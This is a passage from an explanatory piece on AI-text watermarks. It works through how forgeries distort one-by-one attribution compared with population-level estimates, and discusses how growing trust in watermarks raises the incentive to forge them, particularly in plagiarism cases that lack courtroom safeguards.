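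estimated share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Without forgeries, the estimate is (16.8% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 20%, which is correct. With 200 forgeries, it rises only to 22%, but someone judging the texts one by one would misattribute all 160 flagged forgeries.

Watermarks can also be useful without resisting every attack, because most people who post a chatbot's answer have no reason to forge or remove anything. In the example, 87% of flagged texts are still genuine, which is good enough for a website to label posts as possibly AI-generated or decide which ones a moderator should check first. Susser and colleagues add that watermarks make it harder to spread AI content unnoticed, even if a determined person can still do it.

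The objection is that trust makes forgery worthwhile. Once newspapers, employers and courts rely on watermarks, a forger can do more damage with the same effort, so the number of forgeries is unlikely to stay at 200. Microsoft warns of attacks that make real recordings look synthetic and synthetic ones look real, which work best when people rely too heavily on weak signals. *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (Ziv, 2026) makes the related argument that these tools may create false confidence in content marked as genuine.

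How serious this objection is depends on what happens after a detection. In court, lawyers have to explain the evidence, the other side can call its own expert, and a judge oversees the process. Susser and colleagues note that plagiarism cases have far fewer of these safeguards, although catching plagiarism is among the uses of watermarks people are most enthusiastic about. A teacher who accuses a student may not know what a false positive rate is. Susser and colleagues suggest that a university could instead measure how much of its students' work is AI-generated and, if the share is high, change how it assesses students.
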